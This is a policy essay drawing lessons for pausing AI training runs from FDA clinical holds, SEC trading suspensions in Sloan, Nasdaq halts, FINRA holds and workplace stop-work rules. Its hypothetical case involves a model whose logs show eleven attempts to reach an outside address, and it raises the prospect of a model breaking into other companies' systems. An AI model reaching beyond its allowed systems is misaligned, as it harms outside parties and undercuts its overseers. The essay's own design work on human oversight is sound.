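| Product quality | 60 | No certificate showing what a batch contained |
| Animal toxicology | 39 | Too few animal studies to support a human dose |

In 62 of the 67 clinical cases, the FDA acted for reasons other than observed harm to people, mostly to get better safeguards into the trial plan. A sponsor can supply a missing certificate in days, but a new animal study can take months, so no single expiry date would suit both.

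If these holds had expired automatically after three months, at least half of the 64 would have restarted before the FDA was satisfied, along with any of the other 61 whose sponsors still wanted to proceed. Some of those trials would have been harmless. But the sponsors would have had less reason to fix anything, because they could have restarted just by waiting.

Holds on newer therapies last about as long. Clinical Leader (2024) cites an analysis of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022. About 80 percent had ended by the close of the study, after an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19 months. The most common trigger was a patient's death or another adverse event, and the FDA most often asked for changes to the trial plan. The analysis covered only holds that became public, which may not be typical.

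### Stops that nobody ends

If work is allowed to stay stopped, nobody may ever decide what happens to it. Su, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China*, examined 298 trials listed as suspended on the Chinese authorities' register between January 2013 and December 2019. The sponsors had suspended all of these trials themselves, and China had no rules at the time for lifting such suspensions.

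| Outcome | All suspended trials (294 analyzed) | Suspended for more than a year (147) | Suspended over safety (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| Ended early | 80 | 41 | 4 |
| Still on hold | 188 | 99 | 16 |

The lack of a restart rule cannot explain all of this. Safety prompted only about 7 percent of the suspensions with a recorded reason. Sponsors more often cited business strategy or problems with the trial plan, and many may have lost interest in the drug. Some suspensions were also recent. Su and colleagues counted a trial as still on hold unless its sponsor had expressly ended or resumed it, so the 188 probably include trials that everyone involved considered over.

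That ambiguity is a drawback of the default. A sponsor who could leave a trial on hold indefinitely never had to say whether the drug was unsafe, the money had run out or the plan needed another month. A paused run at an AI company could end up in the same state once its staff moved to other projects. The company could point to the pause as evidence of caution, but nobody would find out what the alert meant, and the next run on the same software might have the same fault. Su and colleagues recommend considering a limit on how long a suspension can last.

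A regulator can also take over a pause before it expires. The drug company MacroGenics paused enrollment in a trial of its cancer drug lorigerlimab after serious safety events in four patients, one of whom died because of the treatment. The company told the FDA, which then imposed a partial hold, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*. New patients could not join, but those already enrolled could keep receiving the drug.

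The hold changed very little for patients, since MacroGenics had already stopped enrolling them. The main change was that the company now needed the FDA's permission to resume, whereas it could have lifted its own pause once it was satisfied with its own answer.

The company sponsoring a trial sees the safety reports first and must investigate them promptly. Under the eCFR, if it determines that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must discontinue the trials concerned within five working days. Some trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review the results as they come in and advise the sponsor on whether to continue. Only about 17 percent of the suspended Chinese trials had one. The regulator relies on what the sponsor sends it and needs an answer to each problem it has raised.

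A company that expects to lose control of the restart has some reason not to pause. The FDA counters this by requiring sponsors to report serious side effects, so a sponsor cannot keep control by staying quiet. In an AI company, a research manager might prefer to fix a suspicious environment informally if a formal pause would give someone else control of the restart. Automatic alerts that reach the reviewer and the manager at the same time would make an informal fix harder.

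The partial hold also shows that different parts of the work can have different defaults. During a full suspension, the FDA can let patients stay on a drug because stopping it suddenly can be dangerous. A company could similarly keep a large training run stopped when the pause expires but let small diagnostic jobs proceed.

### Ending the project by default

The FDA can close a stalled application, though the process is slow. If every trial under an application has been on hold for a year or more, the agency may move the application to inactive status. It must first give the sponsor 30 days to object, unless the sponsor requested the change. Once the application is inactive, the sponsor returns or disposes of its drug supplies and no longer has to file annual reports.

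To resume, the sponsor must send a new plan, and it can begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a hold. Read alone, that provision would let a trial the agency had stopped restart if the agency didn't respond, although the separate ban on resuming a held trial without notice from the agency presumably still applies. Companies that combine several defaults in one policy should check for similar gaps. Otherwise, a manager could restart a paused run by canceling it and submitting it again as new work.

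After five inactive years, the FDA may propose to terminate the application, and a sponsor who doesn't respond within 30 days loses it. A hold takes at least six years to end in termination this way. If a trial presents an immediate and substantial danger, the agency can terminate the application at once and reinstate it later if the sponsor removes the danger.

Automatically terminating a project when an internal pause reaches a short deadline would be a poor choice. It would discourage the engineer from stopping a run, and tempt the team to avoid a stop, even more than a very long pause would. An executive who wanted the chips for something else could also end the project by letting the time run out, without having to argue that it was unsafe.

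Forcing a choice is less risky if the company sets a deadline for making a decision rather than a date when the project automatically ends. A senior person might have to state in writing, by a set date, whether the run will restart, needs specified further work or is over. The team then gets an answer, and an executive cannot cancel the run by staying silent.

Inactive status would also be easier to use in AI than in medicine. A company can save the model's current state, give the chips to another project and require a new plan before the run returns. This takes pressure off the investigator, because nobody is paying for idle machines while she works. By the time she finishes, the engineers may have forgotten details or moved to other teams, which would make restarting harder, so inactive status suits a wait of months better than a wait of days.

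### When the clock presses on the reviewer

A deadline may change what a reviewer decides. The best-known evidence comes from a later stage of the FDA's work, when it decides whether a company can sell a drug. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the agency's reviews, and in return the FDA has agreed to finish most reviews within a time limit. The limit is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was twelve months at first and ten from 1997. A missed deadline doesn't approve the drug, but repeated failures could cost the agency money that pays its staff.

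In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before their deadlines later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug was withdrawn or received a "black box" warning, a prominent safety notice on its label. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data.

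The corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. He maintained that the conclusion was right.

The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs with severe problems among those approved near the deadline and 11 among the others. If the rate had been 5 percent in both groups, about four of the near-deadline drugs would have had severe problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine drugs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, but a handful of misclassified drugs could change the result considerably.

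Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data, first examining the timing of the FDA's approvals of 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold from its peak. Before the deadline existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

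They then compared the later records of 337 drugs approved under the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the rest. These estimates adjust for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience with the FDA.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli took the agency's side in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other factors that could explain the link between time limits and safety problems. With cleaned data and added variables, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant." Nardinelli had also answered the 2008 study as an FDA economist, so he was defending his employer's record. But Carpenter had already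 had to correct his data once, so the charge of further errors is hard to dismiss.

A difficult drug may take longer to review and also be more likely to cause trouble later, which would produce a link between the deadline and later trouble even if the deadline did no harm. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because drugs approved after the deadline took even longer to review, and Carpenter and colleagues put those in the comparison group. But that group also contains quick, easy approvals, so the comparison cannot show whether the deadline did harm.

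The finding that officials hurry to finish before a deadline looks solid, but it is uncertain whether the hurry made drugs less safe. Even if it did, patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could still do more good than harm.

Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees led them to suspect that the harm arises because officials under pressure neglect the last stages of a review, such as the label warnings and the risk management plan. A hurried reviewer at an AI company might likewise be right to restart a run but forget to limit its tools or add a monitor. Having the reviewer fill in a short list of restart conditions before she signs would help more than giving her an extra hour.

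Approvals fall after the deadline because a drug that has missed it can no longer count toward the FDA's targets, so officials have less reason to hurry with it. Similarly, a paused run whose review is an hour late could wait behind every run whose review is still on time. Reporting how long each overdue decision has waited, as well as the share of decisions made on time, would keep some pressure on reviewers to finish the late ones.

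Which way a rushed reviewer errs depends on which answer takes the least effort. Carpenter and colleagues studied only approved drugs, but they note that a rejection before the deadline often just sends the work back to the company. An official short of time could therefore meet the deadline with a hasty rejection, as the members of Congress suspected officials of doing with holds on new trials. In AI companies, the managers asking for a restart often outrank the person reviewing the request, so a hasty answer is more likely to be yes.

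The FDA avoids some of this pressure because it can meet its deadline by telling a sponsor that the hold will continue and why. A company should judge its reviewers by whether they answered on time, and never by how many runs they released. Some answers will probably still be late. According to the letter from Rep. Guthrie's office, the FDA's 2022 fee agreement set a goal of answering 90 percent of complete responses within 30 days, which allows one in ten to take longer.

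### Choosing a default for a stopped run

The earlier formula can be adapted to the moment when time runs out and nobody has decided. Let *p* now be the chance that a real danger remains, and let *D* be the number of extra hours until someone decides. *H* is still the harm from restarting with the danger in place, and *c* the cost of each idle hour. Staying stopped is the better default when

*p* × *H* > *c* × *D*.

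In the invented case, the specialist is three hours late. If the chance of a real danger is one in fifty, keeping the run stopped is worthwhile when the harm would exceed the cost of 150 idle hours, or about six days. A model that broke into another company's systems could easily do that much damage. A bad habit that a rollback would remove might do less, so a company could reasonably let the run restart.

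The result is very sensitive to *D*. If nobody decided for three weeks, the harm would have to exceed the cost of almost three years of idle chips. In many of the suspended trials in China, *D* was measured in years. A company that chooses to keep work stopped therefore needs to make someone responsible for ending the wait, and to let the team speed up the decision by supplying evidence. If the only person who can clear a run is on a plane and has no deputy, the run's managers will soon want it to restart automatically when the time runs out.

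For most alerts that suggest a model might reach outside systems, the run should stay stopped when the pause expires until a named person decides what to do. That person may restart the run over the engineer's objection, but has to make the decision personally and sign it. The hypothetical manager could then no longer explain a restart at 4 p.m. by saying that the pause had run out.

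## Writing the rules for renewal

If the security specialist's flight is late and nobody can decide at 4 p.m., it makes sense to extend the engineer's pause until the evening. The company then has to settle whether the same person can extend it again at 9 p.m. and again the next morning.

A limit on the first pause does little if the person it restrains can renew the pause. In the 1970s, the SEC could suspend trading in a stock for only ten days at a time, but it twice kept one company's shares frozen for more than a year by renewing the suspension.

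### Thirty-seven orders in a row

US law lets the SEC suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days when it believes that the public interest and the protection of investors require it. The SEC can do this without notice, a hearing or findings based on a record, which makes the suspension much more like the engineer's pause than like a clinical hold.

On November 29, 1973, the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares for ten days, apparently over press releases it considered false and misleading. When that order expired, the SEC issued another, and it kept doing so until January 26, 1975. Trading then resumed for three months. On April 29, 1975, the SEC suspended the stock again because Canadian police were investigating alleged manipulation of its price. This time it issued 37 consecutive orders, which kept trading suspended until May 2, 1976.

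The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978) ended the practice. Samuel Sloan, who brought the case and argued it himself, owned 13 shares of Canadian Javelin. He had also traded heavily in the stock, including short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less.

He needed two attempts to get a court to rule. In October 1975 an appeals court dismissed his first petition, partly because the SEC had offered him a hearing. The SEC then did not hold it, so he went back to court in April 1976, nine days before the last order ran out. The agency argued that the record did not show whether there was still a live dispute, since it had no plans to suspend the stock again. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, because such short orders would always expire before a court could review them and this company's stock was likely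 to be suspended again.

Properly reviewing a brief pause can take longer than the pause. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) notes that a company can petition against a suspension, but the suspension often ends before the SEC has dealt with the petition. According to Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court*, the SEC has only recently turned down a penny stock company's request to terminate a suspension from the Covid era. An engineer's manager is in a similar position if his only remedy is a complaint that someone will read next month. The best time to review a pause is therefore when deciding whether to renew it, because the work is still stopped and the result of the review still matters.

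Renewals can also hurt people whom the issuer did not consider. Brokers who had sold a suspended stock short had to subtract the undelivered shares from the capital they counted toward the required minimum. Sloan told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that these deductions had led the SEC to find him short of capital and bar him from the securities business for life. This is his own account, but it shows how repeated ten-day orders could do lasting damage that a single order would not.

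### Why the Court rejected the renewals

All nine justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its authority. The agency had read the ten-day limit as applying to each order separately, so it could suspend trading in a stock indefinitely if it checked every ten days that the suspension was still necessary. Justice Rehnquist, writing for six justices, read the limit as the longest that trading could stop for "any single set of circumstances."

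Rehnquist relied first on the wording of the law and then on how the rest of it worked. Congress had let the SEC suspend a stock's registration for up to 12 months, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the agency could get the same result by repeating a ten-day order, it would have little reason to hold the hearing. He thought the short suspension was meant to give the SEC time to prepare its slower remedies, such as asking a court for an injunction.

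The SEC replied that injunctions take time and evidence to obtain and work only against wrongdoers. The Court pointed out that the agency had sued Canadian Javelin at the start of the first series, then kept renewing the suspension for over a year. The Court added that if the agency only wanted investors to know about the suspected fraud, it could publish what it knew on the tenth day and let them decide for themselves.

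The SEC's cleverest argument concerned a second fraud. If the agency discovered one 30 days after the first, it could surely suspend the stock again, and it would make no sense if it couldn't do the same when the second fraud came to light on day ten. Since the law doesn't mention new frauds, the SEC argued, it must also be able to renew a suspension without one. The Court was willing to assume that the SEC could suspend the stock again over a new fraud, but saw that the power to respond to a new event does not include the power to respond repeatedly to the old one.

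The SEC also offered three separate grounds for the second series: the alleged manipulation, a change of management and a failure to file reports. The Court doubted that these were independent, and observed that even if they were, 34 orders would still be without a separate ground.

The SEC had renewed suspensions since 1944, and a Senate committee had once accepted the practice, but neither fact helped the agency. It had apparently never explained in any detail why the law allowed renewals. A similar habit could easily develop in an AI company, where the first extension is an exception, the fifth is routine, and people cite the first four as the authority for it.

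The Court distinguished this case from one in which the SEC discovers a second, unrelated scheme, but did not rule on whether the SEC could then suspend trading again. Hamilton & Associates Law Group thinks that newly discovered manipulation, a serious disclosure failure or a new problem in settling trades could support another suspension. Each suspension is now limited to ten business days.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, worried that the ruling would have no force in practice. The SEC repeated the same sentence about investor protection in almost every public notice, and it had asked Sloan to state under oath why its undisclosed reasons were wrong. An outsider who cannot see the reason for the first order cannot tell whether the second rests on anything new. Brennan wanted the agency to state its reasons for each suspension. For the engineer, that would mean writing two or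 three sentences each time.

### Why shorter periods would not have helped

Canadian Javelin's suspension was far from the longest. Brennan mentions one that lasted 13 years, which would take about 475 ten-day orders. A simple model suggests why a short period offers so little protection. Let *r* be the chance that whoever is in charge renews the pause when a period ends, and suppose that it stays the same each time. A pause made up of periods of length *T* will then last, on average,

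*T* / (1 − *r*).

With a ten-day period, a pause lasts 20 days on average if the chance of renewal, *r*, is 50 percent, 100 days if it is 90 percent, and about 333 days if it is 97 percent. Halving the period to five days would only halve these averages, and people might renew a five-day pause with less thought than a ten-day one. Lowering *r* from 97 to 90 percent would cut the average by 70 percent.

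The 37 orders against Canadian Javelin required 36 renewals in a row. If the SEC had been 90 percent likely to renew each time, a run that long would have had about a 2 percent chance of happening. The case reached the Supreme Court because it was extreme, so the renewal rate across all suspensions may have been lower. But Brennan found many others in the record that had lasted most of a year, and it is hard to believe that anyone at the agency was reviewing each of them afresh.

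An engineer who has paused the work has publicly committed to the view that stopping was right. Shown the same alert a day later, the engineer will tend to give the same answer, while a colleague seeing it for the first time might disagree. This is a good reason to let the engineer begin a pause but not extend it alone. A reviewer's agreement to one extra day also shouldn't be treated as agreement to a month. In the U.S. Supreme Court transcript of the oral argument, a justice raises a related point by asking about a court that upholds the second suspension in a series and then faces 18 more, and the SEC's lawyer concedes that concern about a suspension could differ from one point to another.

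### When there is nothing new to report

A company that copied the Court's approach literally would forbid renewal without new facts. This would be a mistake, because there can be no new facts until the specialist has read the logs.

What matters is how much of the search is finished. Let *p* again be the chance of a real danger, as it stood when the engineer stopped the run, and let *f* be the chance that the investigation so far would have found that danger if it existed. If the investigators have found nothing, the chance that remains is

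*p* × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *p* × *f*).

Suppose *p* was 10 percent. While the specialist is still flying in, *f* is zero, so the chance is still 10 percent and the case for the pause is as strong as it was in the night. If she then spends a day on the logs, using a check that would catch four out of five real problems, and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Most of the reason for waiting is then gone, even though the engineer may feel as uneasy as before.

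The person renewing a pause should be able to cite either new evidence or a specific check that nobody has yet been able to do. For a pending check, they might write that the security specialist lands at seven and will have read the network logs by ten. The same check shouldn't justify a second renewal unless something outside the investigator's control prevented it. If the research manager is slow to hand over the logs, for example, the pause should still be renewable, and the manager should be held responsible for the delay.

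Justice Blackmun's separate opinion in *Sloan* comes close to this. He thought Congress had accepted restrained use of consecutive suspensions in an emergency, for example when the SEC could not adequately warn the public within ten days. He joined the other justices in ruling against the SEC because it had kept renewing the suspension for a year without explaining what the emergency was.

### QMMM and the halt after the halt

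An organization can also obey the limit on one kind of stop while another kind takes its place. On September 26, 2025, the SEC ordered a suspension of trading in QMMM Holdings, a small digital advertising company in Hong Kong. Its shares had risen nearly 1,000 percent in less than three weeks, after the company announced a cryptocurrency strategy and people promoted the stock on social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026).

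The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* says exchange-listed stocks resume trading automatically when a suspension ends. QMMM's stock did not, because Nasdaq, which lists it, halted trading on October 11 under its own rules. Nasdaq (2026) announced on June 17 that it would delist the company unless it appealed. By then the stock had been frozen for more than eight months beyond the SEC's limit. According to QMMM Holdings' *QMMM Announces Receipt of Delisting Notice from Nasdaq* (2026), the company intended to appeal and the halt would continue in the meantime.

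QMMM was one of 14 Asia-based companies that the SEC suspended between September 2025 and early 2026. All 14 stocks were still halted in late April, according to Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026). The exchanges imposed their own halts before trading could resume after the SEC's suspensions. Nasdaq (2025) reported that the SEC's suspension of Platinum Analytics, another of the 14, ran until 11:59 p.m. on October 17, and announced its own halt the next day. Trading would resume only when the company had "fully satisfied Nasdaq's request for additional information."

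There is a fair case for calling this escalation. In *Sloan*, the Court expected the SEC to use its ten days to prepare a longer-lasting measure, and an exchange has separate authority over the stocks it lists. Nasdaq was also asking the companies for information, so they had something to answer. Reopening the market on day eleven might have exposed new buyers to the same promoters, and the people behind the scheme could have gained the most from it.

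But the handover lacked most of what makes escalation worthwhile. Nasdaq set itself no deadline for deciding, and it alone judged whether an answer was complete. The condition for restarting may also have been beyond the companies' control. In most of its orders, the SEC blamed "unknown persons" on social media, and a company cannot easily account for what strangers did. Tejal Shah, a former SEC official now at Cooley, told Bloomberg Government that the timing suggested the SEC and the exchanges were coordinating privately. The SEC and Nasdaq declined to comment.

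For months the halts also had no obvious way to end if the companies' answers fell short. Nasdaq said in a filing early in 2026 that it did not yet have authority to delist a company over this kind of manipulation by outsiders. It asked the SEC for that authority, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026) granted it on June 3. Nasdaq can use the new power only on stocks that the SEC has already suspended, so a ten-day order can now lead to permanent removal. Several commenters on the proposal objected that it would punish companies and shareholders who had done nothing wrong. Nasdaq answered that a stock outsiders can manipulate so easily may not have enough genuine trading to belong on the exchange.

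The halts look more like a way around the ten-day limit than a proper escalation, at least until June. The limit binds the SEC's own orders, so the exchanges probably broke no rule. But trading stayed halted on much the same facts, with no deadline and no new finding that the danger remained. The delisting notice helped QMMM in one respect, because it gave the company a decision it could appeal. In the notice, Nasdaq also cited a new ground, the company's late annual report for a financial year that had ended only days before the halt began.

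An AI company could do the same thing without intending to. The engineer's pause might expire on Tuesday, but the infrastructure team might then withhold the chips until the research manager completes a security questionnaire. The run would stay stopped even though nobody had renewed the pause. A cautious security team could also use the questionnaire this way deliberately, because it knows it would lose an argument about renewal.

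### Holds that need more support as they lengthen

Some rules allow long holds but add requirements at each stage. One example is *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, a rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. It covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. A firm may hold a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone has exploited such a customer financially or is trying to, as when a relative talks an older customer into emptying her account.

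The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must give its reason for the hold to everyone authorized to use the account and to the customer's trusted contact, except anyone it suspects or cannot reach. The hold expires after 15 business days, but the firm can add 10 more if the review supports its original belief. It can add another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court. These periods total 55 business days, or about 11 weeks. A state authority or a court can shorten or extend the hold at any point.

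The last stage was added later. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11*, the rule took effect in February 2018 and originally allowed 25 business days in all. FINRA (2022) announced the extra 30 days and extended the power to hold payments to cover trades. More than doubling the maximum after four years suggests that 25 days had been too few for some investigations. Because the extra time depends on a report to the authorities, it is probably meant to let them investigate before the money leaves. However, a customer whose broker is wrong may now wait 11 weeks for her savings.

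FINRA's stages are a better model for an AI company than the SEC's ten-day orders, but they are less strict than they appear. The firm itself grants both extensions. The firm must specify which supervisory, compliance or legal staff may place or extend a hold, which keeps the decision away from salespeople, but the rule doesn't require a second person to approve an extension. The firm also only has to tell an authority about the case, so a hold can run to 55 days even if the authority never replies.

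The UK's money-laundering regime goes further by requiring a judge's approval for the last stage of a hold. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the authorities for consent to make it. If they refuse in time, the payment stays blocked for a fixed moratorium, and investigators who need longer have to persuade a judge. Asking an outsider for permission takes longer than notifying them, which also lets them step in, but it prevents a hold from continuing just because the outsider is too busy to review it.

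Congress has also explicitly allowed the SEC to renew its orders in emergencies that disrupt the whole market. Under the U.S. Code, these orders can last up to ten business days, including extensions. To go beyond that, the SEC must find that the emergency still exists and that continuing the order is necessary. No order can last more than 30 calendar days, and the President can end one sooner.

| Hold | First period | What an extension requires | Who grants it | Total cap |
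|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC suspension of one stock | Up to 10 business days | New circumstances, a question *Sloan* left open | SEC | 10 business days for one set of circumstances |
| SEC order in a market emergency | Up to 10 business days | A finding that the emergency continues and the order is still necessary | SEC | 30 calendar days |
| FINRA hold on a customer's payment or trade | 15 business days | A supportive internal review; for the last 30 days, also a report to an authority | The brokerage firm | 55 business days, unless an authority or court changes it |
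| Nasdaq halt after an SEC suspension | No fixed period | Nothing; the halt continues until the company satisfies the exchange | Nasdaq | None |

The SEC's emergency power shows that the same body can reasonably renew its own order if a firm cap will soon end it. In the model above, the cap ends the pause whatever the value of *r*. Without a cap, limiting the pause depends on the honesty and independence of whoever renews it. A small AI company with only two people qualified to judge an alert might therefore have to rely on a cap.

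FINRA's rule also protects firms that follow its steps from being found in breach of certain other FINRA rules, under which a delayed payment might otherwise count as misconduct, though it does not require firms to place holds. This protection is worth copying. An engineer who records her reason and properly requests a renewal could be protected in the same way, so that nobody later treats the delay as a failure to do her job.

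### A larger majority each time

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggests another way to make renewal harder. A government could take extraordinary powers after a terrorist attack, but the legislature would have to vote repeatedly to keep them in force, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last. As the shock faded, a growing minority could end the emergency.

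A government with a stable majority can win an ordinary renewal vote year after year. A rising bar for renewal addresses that weakness, but it could fail even in government. Frightened politicians may vote for renewal in such large numbers that the higher bar makes no difference. Or a minority may end the powers while the danger is still serious, or threaten to do so to bargain for something unrelated.

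A government usually gains from keeping emergency powers, so the rule for renewing them should push towards ending them. The incentives are different for a paused AI run, because an engineer gains very little from keeping it stopped and her managers lose money every hour. A lapse also has different consequences, since the police and the courts still have their normal powers after emergency powers end, whereas restarting the run puts the suspected danger back in operation.

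Raising the vote threshold at each renewal also makes a pause hard to sustain in a small group. A committee of five might need three votes to renew a pause the first time, four the second and five the third. If the danger is real and each member, judging independently, has an 80 percent chance of seeing that the investigators need more time, the first vote succeeds about 94 percent of the time, the second about 74 percent and the third about 33 percent. The danger and the quality of the members' judgment are the same each time. Because the third vote must be unanimous, a single member with a product deadline can restart the run by voting against renewal.

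Members of a real committee talk to each other, so their votes would not be independent, and a clear danger would convince all five. The rising vote threshold does most harm in doubtful cases, which are the ones pauses are meant for. If a failed renewal vote left the run stopped and only sent the decision elsewhere, the harm would be smaller, but the extra votes would serve little purpose.

Ackerman's proposal is still right that renewal should get harder with time. In a safety pause, each renewal should require better evidence than the last, for the reason given by the formula for a fruitless search. A third renewal might require the investigators to list what they have ruled out and what they would do with the extra days. Investigators who have been working on the problem could do this much more easily than those who are stalling.

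### Halts that nobody outside asked for

The people who stop the work sometimes benefit from leaving it stopped. For example, listed companies in mainland China have requested trading halts in their own shares to sit out a market crash. The halt keeps the quoted price from falling by preventing shareholders from selling, including those who urgently need the money. If the company also decides when its reason for the halt has passed, it has little incentive to resume trading while the market is falling.

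Hong Kong's exchange responded to very long suspensions by setting a deadline after which it can delist a company whose shares are still not trading. The threat gives managers a strong reason to publish missing accounts or fix whatever else stopped trading. But delisting can also hurt shareholders who had no part in the delay by making their shares harder to sell, a prospect QMMM's investors also face.

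An AI team could also use a voluntary pause to avoid a recorded failure in a safety review. If a run is likely to fail, the team can pause it "for further analysis" and wait for the reviewers to move on or the standard to change. Renewal rules should therefore apply to pauses that the team itself requests, even though nobody objects to them.

A total cap limits all of these delays only if the company counts time from the first stop and includes every later hold that arises from the same alert, whichever team imposes it and whatever they call it. Otherwise the engineer, the security staff and the infrastructure team could each use a full allowance in turn. A second alert on the same run should start a new count only if it has a different cause, and someone other than the engineer should decide whether it does.

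## Building the path to a higher decision-maker

A total cap forces someone to make a final decision, but the company still has to choose who. In the invented case, the engineer and the research manager may disagree even after the security specialist has read the logs. The manager promised the model by the end of the month, so if he settles the disagreement, he will be ruling in his own favor.

The company could put several people between the engineer and the final decision. Each extra step gives people who know the work another chance to settle the dispute, but it also adds hours and makes the engineer more likely to give up. A time limit for each step would keep the dispute from stalling at any one of them. The company also has to decide whether the run stays stopped in the meantime, because a ruling that the run was dangerous does little good if the manager has already restarted it.

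Either the engineer has to show that the run is dangerous or the manager has to show that it is safe, and this burden of proof may decide doubtful cases. Finally, the last person on the path may or may not belong to the chain that profits from a restart. The manager's own boss, for example, probably also wants the model by the end of the month.

### Refusing work in Ontario

A worker in Ontario can refuse a job if they have reason to believe that a machine, the state of the workplace or the threat of violence is likely to endanger them. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* describes the procedure. The worker immediately tells the supervisor why they are refusing. The supervisor must investigate at once, with the worker and a worker safety representative present, while the worker waits somewhere safe nearby. If this resolves the problem, the worker goes back to the job.

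A worker who is not satisfied can continue to refuse, but now needs "reasonable grounds" to believe the danger remains. Someone on either side must then notify a government inspector. The inspector consults both sides and decides in writing whether the circumstances are likely to endanger anyone. If they are, the inspector typically orders the employer to fix the hazard.

The worker can therefore go straight from the supervisor to an official with no stake in the employer's output, without needing permission. The guide doesn't set a limit in hours for either stage.

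While waiting for the inspector, the employer can offer the job to a second worker, but must tell them that a colleague refused it and why. A worker representative must be present for that conversation, and the second worker has the same right to refuse.

In the invented case, the manager might look for another engineer willing to restart the run. It would be much better to tell that engineer about the eleven attempts to reach an outside address, with a safety representative present, than to leave her to find them in the log. But this protection is weaker in an AI company, because the second engineer would be risking mostly other people's systems. A second worker in Ontario has to stand next to the suspect machine, and so has good reason to listen.

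Stopping a job for everybody has stricter requirements. Certified members of a workplace's joint health and safety committee, who have special training, can do it in "dangerous circumstances", which means that someone is breaking safety law, the breach endangers a worker, and delay risks serious danger. A certified member who suspects this first asks a supervisor to investigate. If the member still sees a danger, they bring in a certified member from the other side. For example, a member representing workers needs one representing the employer. If the two agree, they can direct the employer to stop the work, and the employer must comply immediately. If they disagree, either can call an inspector, and the work presumably continues until the inspector decides.

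A certified member can stop work alone if the employer has volunteered for this in writing, or if the Ontario Labour Relations Board, a tribunal, has found that the joint procedure did not protect the employer's workers well enough. When the member orders a stop, the employer must stop work before investigating. The employer can ask for the stop to end, but only the member who ordered it or an inspector can agree.

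An AI company could borrow the idea that an employer loses some control after handling disputes badly. If an audit found that managers had restarted runs without good reason, engineers could have a stronger pause power for the next six months.

Employers, workers and union representatives can also complain to the tribunal, within 30 days, that a certified member acted recklessly or in bad faith by stopping work or failing to stop it. The tribunal can remove the member's certification. Ontario handles the kind of sabotage that Hastings-Woodhouse feared by having an outsider judge it later, so the employer has no excuse to ignore the stop in the meantime.

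The guide does not include figures for how many refusals reach an inspector or how many inspectors uphold. Without both numbers, it is hard to know whether supervisors settle most disputes fairly or workers give up after the first stage, since either would keep inspectors' caseloads low. The only available trend is from a training company, OSG. Its *what to do when your workers refuse to work* reports that refusals doubled between February and March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Workers apparently use the right when a danger is new and obvious, but a puzzling line in a log is a much less obvious sign of danger.

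### Hanford's two vetoes

Hanford, in Washington State, once made plutonium for the US government, and contractors now clean up its radioactive waste. Any employee there can stop work if they believe it is unsafe, or if they want to clarify an instruction or propose another safeguard. The Department of Energy's *Stop Work* (2010) sets out a three-level version of the procedure, DOE-0343.

| Level | Who is involved | What has to happen | Deadline |
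|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The employee | Leave the work in a safe state and tell the supervisor and affected workers | Immediately |
| First attempt | The supervisor and the employee | Reach "mutual agreement" on what the work needs before it resumes | None |
| Unresolved stop | Company management and the union safety representative | Agree that the issue is resolved | None |

The work stays stopped throughout. If the first attempt fails, the supervisor must notify the people at the next level, so the dispute moves up even if the employee would rather let it drop. The supervisor also tells the department's own representative at the facility, who has no deciding vote under the procedure. The employee can also contact a separate employee concerns program.

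The procedure also covers what happens when the night engineer's shift ends. Before work resumes, the supervisor must explain the resolution to the person who stopped it, or to the safety representatives if that person has gone home or on vacation. The manager at Hanford therefore could not avoid giving an explanation by waiting for the engineer to leave. Employees who want to stay anonymous can ask a representative to call the stop for them.

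A third revision replaced this version in November 2013. The Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2013) keeps the same list of people to contact about an unresolved stop.

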